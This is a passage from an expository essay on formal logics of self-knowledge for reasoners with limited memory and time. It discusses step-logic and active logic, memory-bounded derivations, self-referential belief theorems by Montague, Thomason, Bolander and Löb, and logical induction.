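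The size of active memory is easy to change. Elgot-Drapkin and her colleagues found that eight was the smallest size that produced effective behavior in several domains, and larger sizes gave no advantage. They were surprised by how closely this matched the psychologist George Miller's estimate that human short-term memory holds seven items, plus or minus two. The match is weak evidence of a common limit, because they mention the result in a footnote without naming the domains or reporting the trials. The units also differ, since one item in the program is a whole logical formula of any length.

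They illustrate the program with a memory of four items. It starts with the belief that Tweety is a bird, and at cycle 3 it observes that Tweety is an ostrich:

| Cycle | Active memory, oldest item first | Item pushed out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tweety is a bird | None |
| 1 | Tweety is a bird; birds fly | None |
| 2 | Tweety is a bird; birds fly; Tweety flies | None |
| 3 | Tweety is a bird; birds fly; Tweety flies; Tweety is an ostrich | None |
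| 4 | Birds fly; Tweety flies; Tweety is an ostrich; ostriches do not fly | Tweety is a bird |
| 5 | Tweety flies; Tweety is an ostrich; ostriches do not fly; Tweety does not fly | Birds fly |

At cycle 5, active memory contains both "Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly". The program can find this contradiction quickly because it has only four sentences to compare. It ranks observations above deductions, but it deduced both sentences, so to choose between them it would also have to compare the evidence behind them. Elgot-Drapkin and her colleagues want it to keep "Tweety does not fly", and they say that resolving contradictions is very hard in general.

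With only three places in active memory, the program would not have detected the contradiction. "Tweety is a bird" would leave at cycle 3 and "birds fly" at cycle 4. At cycle 5, "Tweety does not fly" would push out "Tweety flies", so the two sentences would never be there together. This would do little harm, because the better conclusion is the later one. If the program had first learned that Tweety was an ostrich and later concluded by default that Tweety flies, it could have lost the better conclusion without detecting a conflict.

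The long-term store can hold contradictions indefinitely. The program detects an inconsistency only when it produces a sentence and its negation in active memory. A small active memory therefore limits both the damage from contradictions and the reasoner's ability to discover them.

### When forgetting looks like ignorance

This program introspects by searching its active memory. At cycle 4, a search for "Tweety is a bird" finds nothing because newer sentences have displaced it. The program has not rejected this belief or learned anything against it.

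In SL7, if a sentence is missing from the belief set, the reasoner does not believe it. That inference fails if the reasoner keeps some of its beliefs outside the set being checked. In the limited-memory version of active logic in *Active Logics*, the long-term store holds the complete belief set, and active memory holds only a small selection from it. If a sentence is missing from active memory, that shows only that the reasoner is not using it now.

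The published runs of the Brother problem have no memory limit, but adding one produces a false conclusion. Suppose a man with eight places in active memory learns that he has a brother (B), then thinks about eight other things, which displace B. When someone asks whether he has a brother, he recalls the brother axiom, "if I did not believe a moment ago that I have a brother, then I have none". He searches active memory, does not find B, and concludes that he has no brother.

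If everything in his long-term store counts as a belief, his report that he did not believe B is false. If only active sentences count, the report is true, but the brother axiom is false, because a person can have a brother without thinking about him. He reaches the wrong conclusion in either case. He also has no contradiction to correct, because B is not in active memory alongside ¬B. The SL7 reasoner would have kept B through all eight steps and avoided the mistake.

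The program's list of recent facts is a partial remedy. A sentence on this list cannot take part in new inferences, but it can block a default conclusion. Suppose the program has established that Tweety does not fly, then processes other information until every sentence about Tweety has left active memory. If Tweety comes up again soon, the rule that birds fly would normally lead the program to conclude that he flies, but the list still contains the fact that he does not, which blocks the conclusion.

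The protection lasts only until the fact expires, after which the program can again conclude that Tweety flies. No fixed expiry time is long enough for a man who last thought about his brother a year ago. A longer expiry time prevents more errors but makes the list longer. If active memory holds eight items and one of them changes per cycle, an expiry time of 20 cycles gives a list of about 28 sentences, and one of 1,000 cycles gives about 1,008.

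The chronological record never loses anything, so it could in principle prevent all such errors. The program can also use it to recover an unachieved goal that has left active memory. The record keeps rejected sentences too, marked as incorrect, because Elgot-Drapkin and her colleagues hoped that a later version of the program would learn by looking for patterns in its past reasoning.

The record keeps growing for as long as the program runs. If the program discards one sentence every tenth of a second, the record gains 864,000 entries a day. The newest entries are the easiest to reach, which helps the program confirm that it held a belief a moment ago. To establish that it has never held a belief, it has to search the whole record. An index would speed up the search for an exact sentence but take up more space. When the program finds a sentence, it must also check whether it has since rejected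 that sentence.

A reasoner with limited active memory must decide how far to search before it says that it does not believe something. Searching only active memory is fast, but the reasoner then can't tell a belief it has forgotten from one it never had. Searching all of memory takes longer as the reasoner gets older. Step-logic avoids the choice by keeping all current beliefs in one set. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis describe it as a formalization and abstraction of the earlier memory model. They intended to add a notion of relevance later, so that the set would contain only beliefs relevant to the current situation. That would bring the problem back, since a belief could then be missing from the set merely because it was irrelevant.

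### Counting the time spent thinking

A reasoner with a deadline must also know how much of its time its own thinking has used. *Active Logics*, whose authors include Nirkhe, describes a planner, Dudley, who tracks this time. At step 0, Dudley learns that the train will reach Nell in 50 steps and that she is 30 paces away. He works backward from the goal. He must pull her off the track, but first he must untie her, and before that he must run to her.

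At each step, Dudley estimates how long the plan will take by adding the time he still needs to work out its details and the time he needs to carry it out. For pulling Nell off the track, he allows one step to decide when to do it and one to do it. The estimate refers to the plan as it stood one step earlier, so his knowledge of his own plan lags by one step, as negative introspection does in SL7.

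| Step | Plan | Estimate for the previous step's plan | Step + estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pull | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Release, pull | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Run, release in three stages, pull | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | Run from home, release in three stages, pull | 9 | 13 |

If the last column exceeds 50, Dudley stops developing the plan, though he may use it later. Here it is well below 50, so he considers the plan feasible and continues.

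The estimate at step 4 is far too low because it allows three steps for planning the run but none for running. If each pace takes one step, the run takes 30 steps, the release 3 and the pull 1, so Dudley has to set off by step 16. He has time to discover this only because the missing part is not much longer. The planner cannot estimate parts of a plan that it has not worked out yet. "Feasible" thus means that Dudley has not yet found the plan too long. Like other conclusions drawn from an absence, this may change as he continues to think.

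Other researchers' systems calculate in advance how long to deliberate. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues object that these systems don't count the time this calculation takes. Counting it would require a further calculation, which also takes time, and so on. Their own planner avoids this regress because it doesn't predict how long it will deliberate. Its clock advances at every step, whether Dudley is choosing an action, estimating how long the action will take, or checking that estimate against the deadline. The other systems also need to know the probabilities and values of different outcomes, which Dudley doesn't know if he has never rescued anyone before.

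This account is correct when time is measured in steps. It is also correct in seconds if every step takes the same time, but Dudley is likely to take longer to apply all his rules to 10,000 beliefs than to ten. His clock can therefore run slow compared with the train as his belief set grows. Elgot-Drapkin and her colleagues recognize that applying every rule at once is unrealistic, and that refining a plan should take longer than a single use of modus ponens.

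They propose two limits. The first restricts active memory to K beliefs, selected for their relevance to the current focus of attention. The current time and the focus are also always available. The second limits the amount of inference per step. Each rule uses a set number of units, and the total for the rules applied in one step must not exceed the reasoner's capacity. For example, if modus ponens uses 1 unit, refining a plan uses 4 and the capacity is 10, Dudley can refine two plans and apply modus ponens twice, or apply modus ponens ten times. They leave open how to set the number of units for each rule.

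Choosing which beliefs to keep active is also difficult. A simple queue can easily lead the reasoner away from its task, so when planning, it focuses on one feasible plan at a time. A reasoner under severe time pressure would have a narrower focus than one planning at leisure. If too many beliefs are relevant, the implemented program picks among them at random, so two runs with the same information may reach different conclusions by the same step.

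### What two active beliefs are enough for

Elgot-Drapkin and her colleagues state a theorem that an active logic whose active memory holds only K beliefs can, using a simple method of fetching beliefs, eventually derive everything that one with unlimited memory derives. The theorem assumes that K is at least two, that all the inference rules are monotonic, and that new observations never conflict with what the reasoner already believes.

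The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Suppose the reasoner has 1,000 stored beliefs and needs a particular pair of them for modus ponens. The SL7 reasoner would find the pair in one step. A reasoner with only two active beliefs, trying one pair per step in an unlucky order, could need 499,500 steps. At a tenth of a second per step, that is nearly fourteen hours, which is too long for Dudley to wait for a plan, even if the theorem guarantees that he will get it.

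The theorem requires all rules to be monotonic, meaning that a new belief never removes an old conclusion. This excludes the most important kinds of self-knowledge in step-logic. The clock rule violates the condition because Now(11) replaces Now(10), and Elgot-Drapkin and her colleagues explicitly exclude it. Negative introspection violates it too, since a reasoner that gains the belief p can no longer conclude that it lacks p. The theorem therefore guarantees that a small active memory is eventually enough for ordinary deductions, but not for a reasoner's beliefs about the time or about what it does not believe.

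### Trading memory for time

Other researchers have studied how much more time a reasoner needs for ordinary deductions when it has less memory. *Verifying space and time requirements for resource-bounded agents* (Bertoli, Ghidini and Serafini, 2007) defines a reasoner's effective reasoning capability as what it can infer from its knowledge base within given limits of memory and time. To determine this capability, the paper describes the reasoner as a system that moves between states, and a program checks whether the reasoner can reach a state in which it believes a given conclusion. This is a form of model checking, which engineers also use to find errors in hardware and software.

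Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2008), in *Verifying time, memory and communication bounds in systems of reasoning agents*, give a numerical example. The reasoner can read a premise into memory or draw an inference, and either operation takes one step and may overwrite a sentence already there. It can reread a premise at any time, but it has to derive an overwritten conclusion again. Its only rules are modus ponens and a rule for joining two sentences with "and". The premises are:

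- A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄
- (A₁ and A₂) → B₁
- (A₃ and A₄) → B₂
- (B₁ and B₂) → C

The goal is "A₁ and A₂ and C". With room for three sentences, the reasoner needs 17 steps, and with room for four it needs 14:

| Part of the derivation | Steps with three places | Steps with four places |
|---|---|---|
| Derive "A₁ and A₂", then B₁ | 5 | 5 |
| Derive "A₃ and A₄", then B₂ | 5 | 5 |
| Join B₁ and B₂, then derive C | 3 | 3 |
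| Derive "A₁ and A₂" again | 3 | 0 |
| Join it to C | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 14 |

The reasoner needs "A₁ and A₂" for both B₁ and the goal. With four places, it can keep this sentence while it works on the rest. With three, it must overwrite the sentence to make room for A₃ and A₄ alongside B₁. With two, it cannot reach the goal.

The example also shows how self-knowledge competes with other reasoning for memory. Suppose the reasoner keeps one belief about itself throughout the derivation, such as "I did not believe C at step 1". If it has three places, only two are left for the derivation, and it can never reach the goal. If it has four, it can still finish, but it needs 17 steps instead of 14. Alechina and her colleagues do not consider this case. Their reasoners' own sentences contain no expression for belief, so only an outside observer can describe what the reasoners believe.

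A reasoner with three places would also give a misleading answer if someone asked it, halfway through, whether it had worked out "A₁ and A₂". It would search its memory and find nothing, although it had derived the sentence a few steps earlier and would soon derive it again.

Reasoners can also save memory and time by sending each other messages. In another example from Alechina and colleagues, a single reasoner derives a contradiction from four sentences in seven operations, using three places in memory. Two reasoners with two places each can do it in five rounds if one copies a sentence from the other, which it would otherwise have had to derive or remember itself.

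In general, it is hard to guess the best use of a given amount of memory. Albore, Alechina and colleagues (2006), in *Model-Checking Memory Requirements of Resource-Bounded Reasoners*, found that memory limits and the length of a derivation are closely related. Albore, Bertoli and Ghidini (2009), in *Bounded-Resource Reasoning as (Strong or Classical) Planning*, report that even simple problems can have counterintuitive strategies for saving time and memory. A designer can use a model checker to find such a strategy before the reasoner starts work. Dudley would have to search for one while the train approached, using the time and memory he was trying to save.

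Limited resources do not have to affect self-knowledge in this way. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev, 2024) studies reasoners that draw all logical conclusions for free but must pay for new information. In its example, two countries share the cost of a telescope to settle a question about the universe. Each reasoner has complete introspection, so it always knows which facts it does not know, but it may be uncertain about the size of its own budget. Dudley, by contrast, knows from his clock how many steps he has left but has to search his memory to find out whether he already has a plan.

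## Self-referring beliefs and approximate self-knowledge

Unlimited memory and time would keep Dudley from overlooking a plan he already had, but they would not remove every limit on self-knowledge. If a reasoner could hold infinitely many beliefs, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis's oracle could record exactly the sentences missing from the reasoner's belief set at step 1, provided that every name was longer than the sentence it named. But a constant e could name the sentence ¬K(1, e), which means "at step 1 I do not believe this sentence". The oracle would then have to add this sentence if it was missing and leave it out if it was present, which is impossible.

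Moore avoided such sentences by applying L to sentences rather than to their names. Bolander (2003) points out in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* that this makes the language much weaker. A reasoner can say that it believes a particular sentence, but not that some of its beliefs are false or that it has no contradictory beliefs, because these statements need a variable that ranges over beliefs. Bolander therefore applies "I believe" to names, as step-logic does, and asks which reasoners can then be consistent.

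### "I do not believe this sentence"

Banning constants like e would not be enough, because a sentence can also refer to itself by description. One such sentence comes from the formula "I do not believe the sentence that results from putting the name of x in place of the variable in x". Replacing the variable in this formula with the formula's own name gives a sentence β, and the sentence that β describes is β itself. So β means "I do not believe β", although it contains no name for itself.

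If numbers serve as names, putting a name into a formula becomes a calculation. Even Q, a weak theory of arithmetic, can then prove that β is true if and only if the reasoner does not believe β. With K('p') for "I believe p" without a step number, this is written β ↔ ¬K('β').

Bolander uses β to prove versions of two well-known theorems, by Richard Montague (1963) and Richmond Thomason (1980), and adds a third. In each case, no reasoner can satisfy all the assumptions marked "yes":

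| Assumption | Montague | Thomason | Bolander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the reasoner believes is true | Yes | | |
| For each sentence p, the reasoner believes K('p') → p | Yes | Yes | |
| It believes every theorem of Q | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If it believes p and p → q, it believes q | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It never believes both p and ¬p | | Yes | Yes |
| It has positive introspection | | Yes | Yes |
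| It has negative introspection | | | Yes |

Bolander's theorem is the most damaging to the ideal reasoner, because its assumptions about belief are those of KD45. If the reasoner believes β, then by positive introspection it believes K('β'). It also believes β → ¬K('β'), a theorem of Q, so it believes ¬K('β') and contradicts itself. A consistent reasoner therefore does not believe β. By negative introspection, it then believes ¬K('β'), and since it also believes ¬K('β') → β, it believes β.

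Thomason's theorem assumes that the reasoner trusts each of its own beliefs, and doesn't need negative introspection. Such a reasoner can argue, "If I believe β, then β is true, so I do not believe it. Hence I do not believe β. That is what β means, so β is true." It now believes β, and by positive introspection it believes that it believes β, which contradicts its earlier conclusion. In Montague's theorem the reasoner argues the same way, but the contradiction is between its beliefs and the facts. The theorem assumes that all the reasoner's beliefs are true, so the reasoner does not believe β, yet it has just come to believe β.

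None of these arguments involves time or memory. A finite reasoner escapes them because it cannot believe all of Q's infinitely many theorems, but an infinite reasoner has to give up something else.

### Trusting one's own beliefs

Thomason's reasoner trusts all its beliefs. Löb's theorem, a result about proof in arithmetic that also applies to belief, shows that trusting itself on even a single claim can commit a reasoner to believing that claim. Consider a reasoner that believes every theorem of Q, is closed under modus ponens, has positive introspection, and believes that it has these last two properties. Suppose that it also believes "if I believe that Nell is safe, then Nell is safe". The theorem implies that it already believes that Nell is safe.

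The proof uses a sentence λ that means "if I believe λ, then Nell is safe". The reasoner can argue as follows:

1. If I believe λ, then I also believe that I believe λ.
2. From these two beliefs I would conclude that Nell is safe.
3. If I believe that Nell is safe, then she is.
4. So if I believe λ, Nell is safe. This is exactly what λ means, so λ is true.
5. I now believe λ, so Nell is safe.

The reasoner has learned nothing about Nell or the train. In Moore's logic, the premise Lp → p allowed a reasoner to believe p merely because it believed p but did not require it to, whereas here the reasoner must believe p.

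When "0 = 1" replaces "Nell is safe", the statement becomes "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, this amounts to "I do not believe that 0 = 1". For a reasoner whose beliefs are closed under logic, that means "my beliefs are consistent". By Löb's theorem, if such a reasoner believes that it is consistent, it also believes that 0 = 1, and so is inconsistent. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) derives the corresponding limit on formal proof from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

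The reasoner may in fact be consistent, and someone else may correctly believe that it is. It just cannot hold this belief about itself.

### Accidental self-reference

Bolander gives an example in which self-reference arises by accident, in reply to the possible objection that no practical reasoner would consider β or λ. A robot knows the positions of a black block, a dotted block and a white block. Someone adds a striped block and asks the robot to put it on the dotted one. The robot should notice that it knows nothing about the striped block and ask where it is.

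Suppose a sentence is about the striped block if it contains the block's name. Then "I know nothing about the striped block" is about the striped block. If the robot knows this sentence, it knows something about the block, so the sentence is false. This is a contradiction, because a robot can know only truths.

The robot can avoid this by claiming only that it knows none of the sentences about the block that leave out the word "know". This claim is still false if the robot knows logic, because it then knows that "the striped block is on the floor or it is not". Bolander therefore restricts the claim further, to atomic sentences and their negations. The robot can then say what it needed to say, that it knows no basic fact about the striped block.

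Step numbers would also help, because at step 2 the robot could describe its beliefs at step 1 without the description counting as one of them.

Bolander's general solution keeps the expressive language but limits the assumptions to safe sentences. He imagines an arrow from each sentence to every sentence it refers to. Following the arrows from β eventually leads back to β. Bolander proves that all seven assumptions in the table are jointly consistent with Q if they apply only to what he calls grounded sentences. A sentence is grounded if, for example, it never applies "believes" directly to a variable outside quotation marks.

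This improves on an earlier theorem by Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque, which did not allow such variables even inside quotation marks. Oddly, "John knows that Bill knows something John doesn't" is grounded, because the variable is inside the sentence that John knows, but "Bill knows something John doesn't" is not, so the theorem does not guarantee that a reasoner can safely apply the same principles to it. Bolander then proved a second theorem to cover more sentences of this kind.

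### Does a delay help?

Step-logic leaves the sentences alone and changes the time they refer to. Let F mean "I did not believe F at step 4", and give the SL7 reasoner these two premises at step 1:

- ¬K(4, 'F') → F
- K(4, 'F') → ¬F

The reasoner has no reason to believe F by step 4, so at step 5 it records ¬K(4, 'F'), and at step 6 it concludes F. It can keep this belief forever, because F is true and believing it at step 6 does not change what the reasoner believed at step 4. A delay therefore removes the paradox completely when the sentence refers to a fixed step.

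A sentence that refers to "a moment ago" is harder, because the step it refers to keeps changing. Let D mean "I did not believe D a moment ago". The following runs are a constructed example and do not come from the step-logic papers. The premises are:

- ∀x ((Now(x) ∧ ¬K(x − 1, 'D')) → D)
- ∀x ((Now(x) ∧ K(x − 1, 'D')) → ¬D)

The reasoner follows the rules of Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, with one addition, a positive look-up that adds K(i, 'p') at step i + 1 if p is a belief at step i. The premises arrive at step 1, and nothing else happens. Leaving out all other beliefs, the run is:

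| Step | Did it believe D a step earlier? | Beliefs about D | Truth value of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | None | True |
| 2 | No | None | True |
| 3 | No | D | True |
| 4 | Yes | D | False |
| 5 | Yes | D and ¬D | False |
| 6 | Yes | D and ¬D | False |
| 7 | Yes | ¬D | False |
| 8 | No | ¬D | True |
| 9 | No | D and ¬D | True |
| 10 | Yes | D and ¬D | False |
| 11 | Yes | ¬D | False |
| 12 | No | ¬D | True |

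At step 2 the reasoner records that it did not believe D at step 1, and at step 3 it concludes D. At step 4 it records that it believed D at step 3, which leads to ¬D at step 5. It also inherits D, so it contradicts itself. It notes the contradiction at step 6 and inherits neither sentence at step 7, but it derives ¬D again from its latest record. By step 9 it has a record of not believing D, so it concludes D again while still believing ¬D. From step 5 on, its beliefs about D repeat every four steps.

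Goldberg and her colleagues expected active logic to recover from paradoxes as it does from other contradictions. Under these rules, the reasoner recovers for two steps at a time and then contradicts itself again. It never becomes permanently consistent, though it does not come to believe every sentence. The premises do not cause the contradictions, because they only state what D means and are true at every step.

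One cause is that the reasoner inherits D as if it were a lasting truth, although D, like Now(10), can be true at one step and false at the next. If the reasoner inherits neither D nor ¬D, it believes D at steps 3 and 4, ¬D at steps 5 and 6, D at steps 7 and 8, and so on. It never contradicts itself, but it is wrong at every even step from step 4 onward. These errors occur because it needs one step to record what it believed and another to draw the conclusion, by which time the record is out of date.

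Putting a look-up inside the rule removes the extra step. Suppose the reasoner searches its belief set for D at each step, and concludes D at the next step if the search fails and ¬D if it succeeds. Without inheritance, it believes D at step 2, ¬D at step 3, D at step 4, and so on. It is correct every time, so a self-denying sentence about the previous step is not paradoxical in itself. No such pattern of correct beliefs exists for "I do not believe this sentence now".

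### Beliefs as prices

A reasoner can also avoid the paradox by assigning each sentence a probability instead of either believing it or not. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a reasoner that does this and revises its probabilities every day.

Ordinary probability theory assumes logical omniscience. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, and every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2. So if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an ideal reasoner must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a reasoner that could reasonably give a 7 a probability of about 10 percent until it had calculated the digit.

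"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 30 percent, anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. A slow theorem prover proves finitely many more sentences each day. A trader exploits the reasoner if their possible winnings grow without limit while their possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it with a strategy computable in polynomial time.

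Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes a very long time to run. On day n, the reasoner gives probabilities to the three possible outputs for input n. If these add up to 1.1, a trader can sell one share in each output for a total of $1.10. Exactly one share will turn out to be worth $1, so the trader eventually makes 10 cents. If this kept happening forever, the trader could make unlimited profits, which a logical inductor doesn't allow. Its probabilities must therefore eventually add up to nearly 1, long before anyone knows the outputs.

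Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover. Its beliefs on a given day can be a finite list of sentences and their probabilities, with every other sentence assigned probability 0. Like a step-logic reasoner, it can therefore have a finite set of beliefs that changes from day to day.

### Knowing one's current probabilities

A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities on the same day. Let Pₙ(φ) be its probability for φ on day n. The self-knowledge theorem in Garrabrant and colleagues concerns a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, with a lower bound aₙ and an upper bound bₙ for each day. A program must be able to produce all of these in polynomial time. For any margins δₙ that are positive, shrink to zero and are also easy to compute, there are error limits εₙ that shrink to zero,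 such that on every day n:

- If Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) is not between aₙ − δₙ and bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

For example, let the bounds be 40 and 60 percent every day, and let δₙ be 1/n. On day 100 the margin is one percentage point:

| Actual probability of φ₁₀₀ on day 100 | Probability for "it is between 40 and 60 percent" |
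|---|---|
| 50 percent | More than 1 − ε₁₀₀ |
| 70 percent | Less than ε₁₀₀ |
| 60.5 percent | The theorem sets no limit |

The reasoner can therefore be unsure about itself when its probability is close to a bound. The margin around each bound shrinks, and so do the error limits, but the theorem gives no rate for the error limits. On day 100, ε₁₀₀ might still be so large that the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

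The margins make room for self-denying sentences. Let χₙ mean "on day n, my probability for χₙ is below 50 percent". If the probability were clearly below 50 percent, the reasoner would be almost certain that χₙ was true, so the probability would have to be close to 100 percent. If it were clearly above 50 percent, the reasoner would be almost certain that χₙ was false, so the probability would have to be close to zero. The probability must therefore be very near 50 percent, where the theorem allows the reasoner to be unsure. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probabilities of such sentences converge to 50 percent, or to whatever other threshold is used in the sentences.

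Each χₙ is still either true or false, depending on which side of 50 percent its probability falls. According to MIRI, the probabilities switch sides so irregularly that no polynomial-time method can predict the side for a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking you how likely this claim is to be true: "At ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80 percent." Your best response is to stay so close to 80 percent that you can't tell what the scanner will show.

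A logical inductor can also trust itself to some extent, despite Löb's theorem. If it learns that it will later give a sentence a probability above some threshold, it raises its present probability to at least about that threshold. This again works only approximately. Suppose the sentence is "my later probability for this sentence will be below 80 percent". A reasoner that learns its later probability will be above 80 percent should conclude that the sentence is false, and not trust its later self. To avoid such cases, Garrabrant and colleagues let the reasoner learn its later probability only with limited precision. A logical inductor also learns to expect that its theorem prover, if consistent, will not produce a contradiction within any specified computable period, but it does not have to become certain that the prover never will.

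### Exact but late, or current but approximate

SL7 and logical induction give up different parts of complete self-knowledge:

| | SL7 | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| What the reasoner knows about | Its beliefs at the previous step | Its probabilities on the same day |
| Precision | Exact | Approximate, with shrinking margins |
| When the guarantee applies | From step 2 | Only in the long run |
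| Sentences covered | Those it has met | Any sequence that is easy to compute |

The long-run guarantee allows serious mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues show that changing a logical inductor's beliefs on any finite number of days still leaves a logical inductor. For example, all its probabilities could be set to zero on day 23. It would then give probability zero to "my probability for φ is below 50 percent", even though that statement would be true for every φ on that day. SL7's records do not contain such errors.

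This difference matters to Dudley because he has only 100 steps before the train arrives. If he looks for a plan at step 30, the exact answer at step 31 is only slightly out of date. He cannot tell from a guarantee of eventual accuracy whether his self-knowledge will be accurate by step 30, or by step 100.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the convergence bounds as poor and their algorithm as "ultimately impractical", and MIRI's *New paper* (2016) also calls it inefficient. Garrabrant and colleagues add that the algorithm does not decide what to think about, which Dudley would have to do at every step. They offer it as a theoretical standard for judging more practical methods. In that role it has an advantage over Moore's ideal reasoner, because a computer could run it and its language can express sentences like χₙ.
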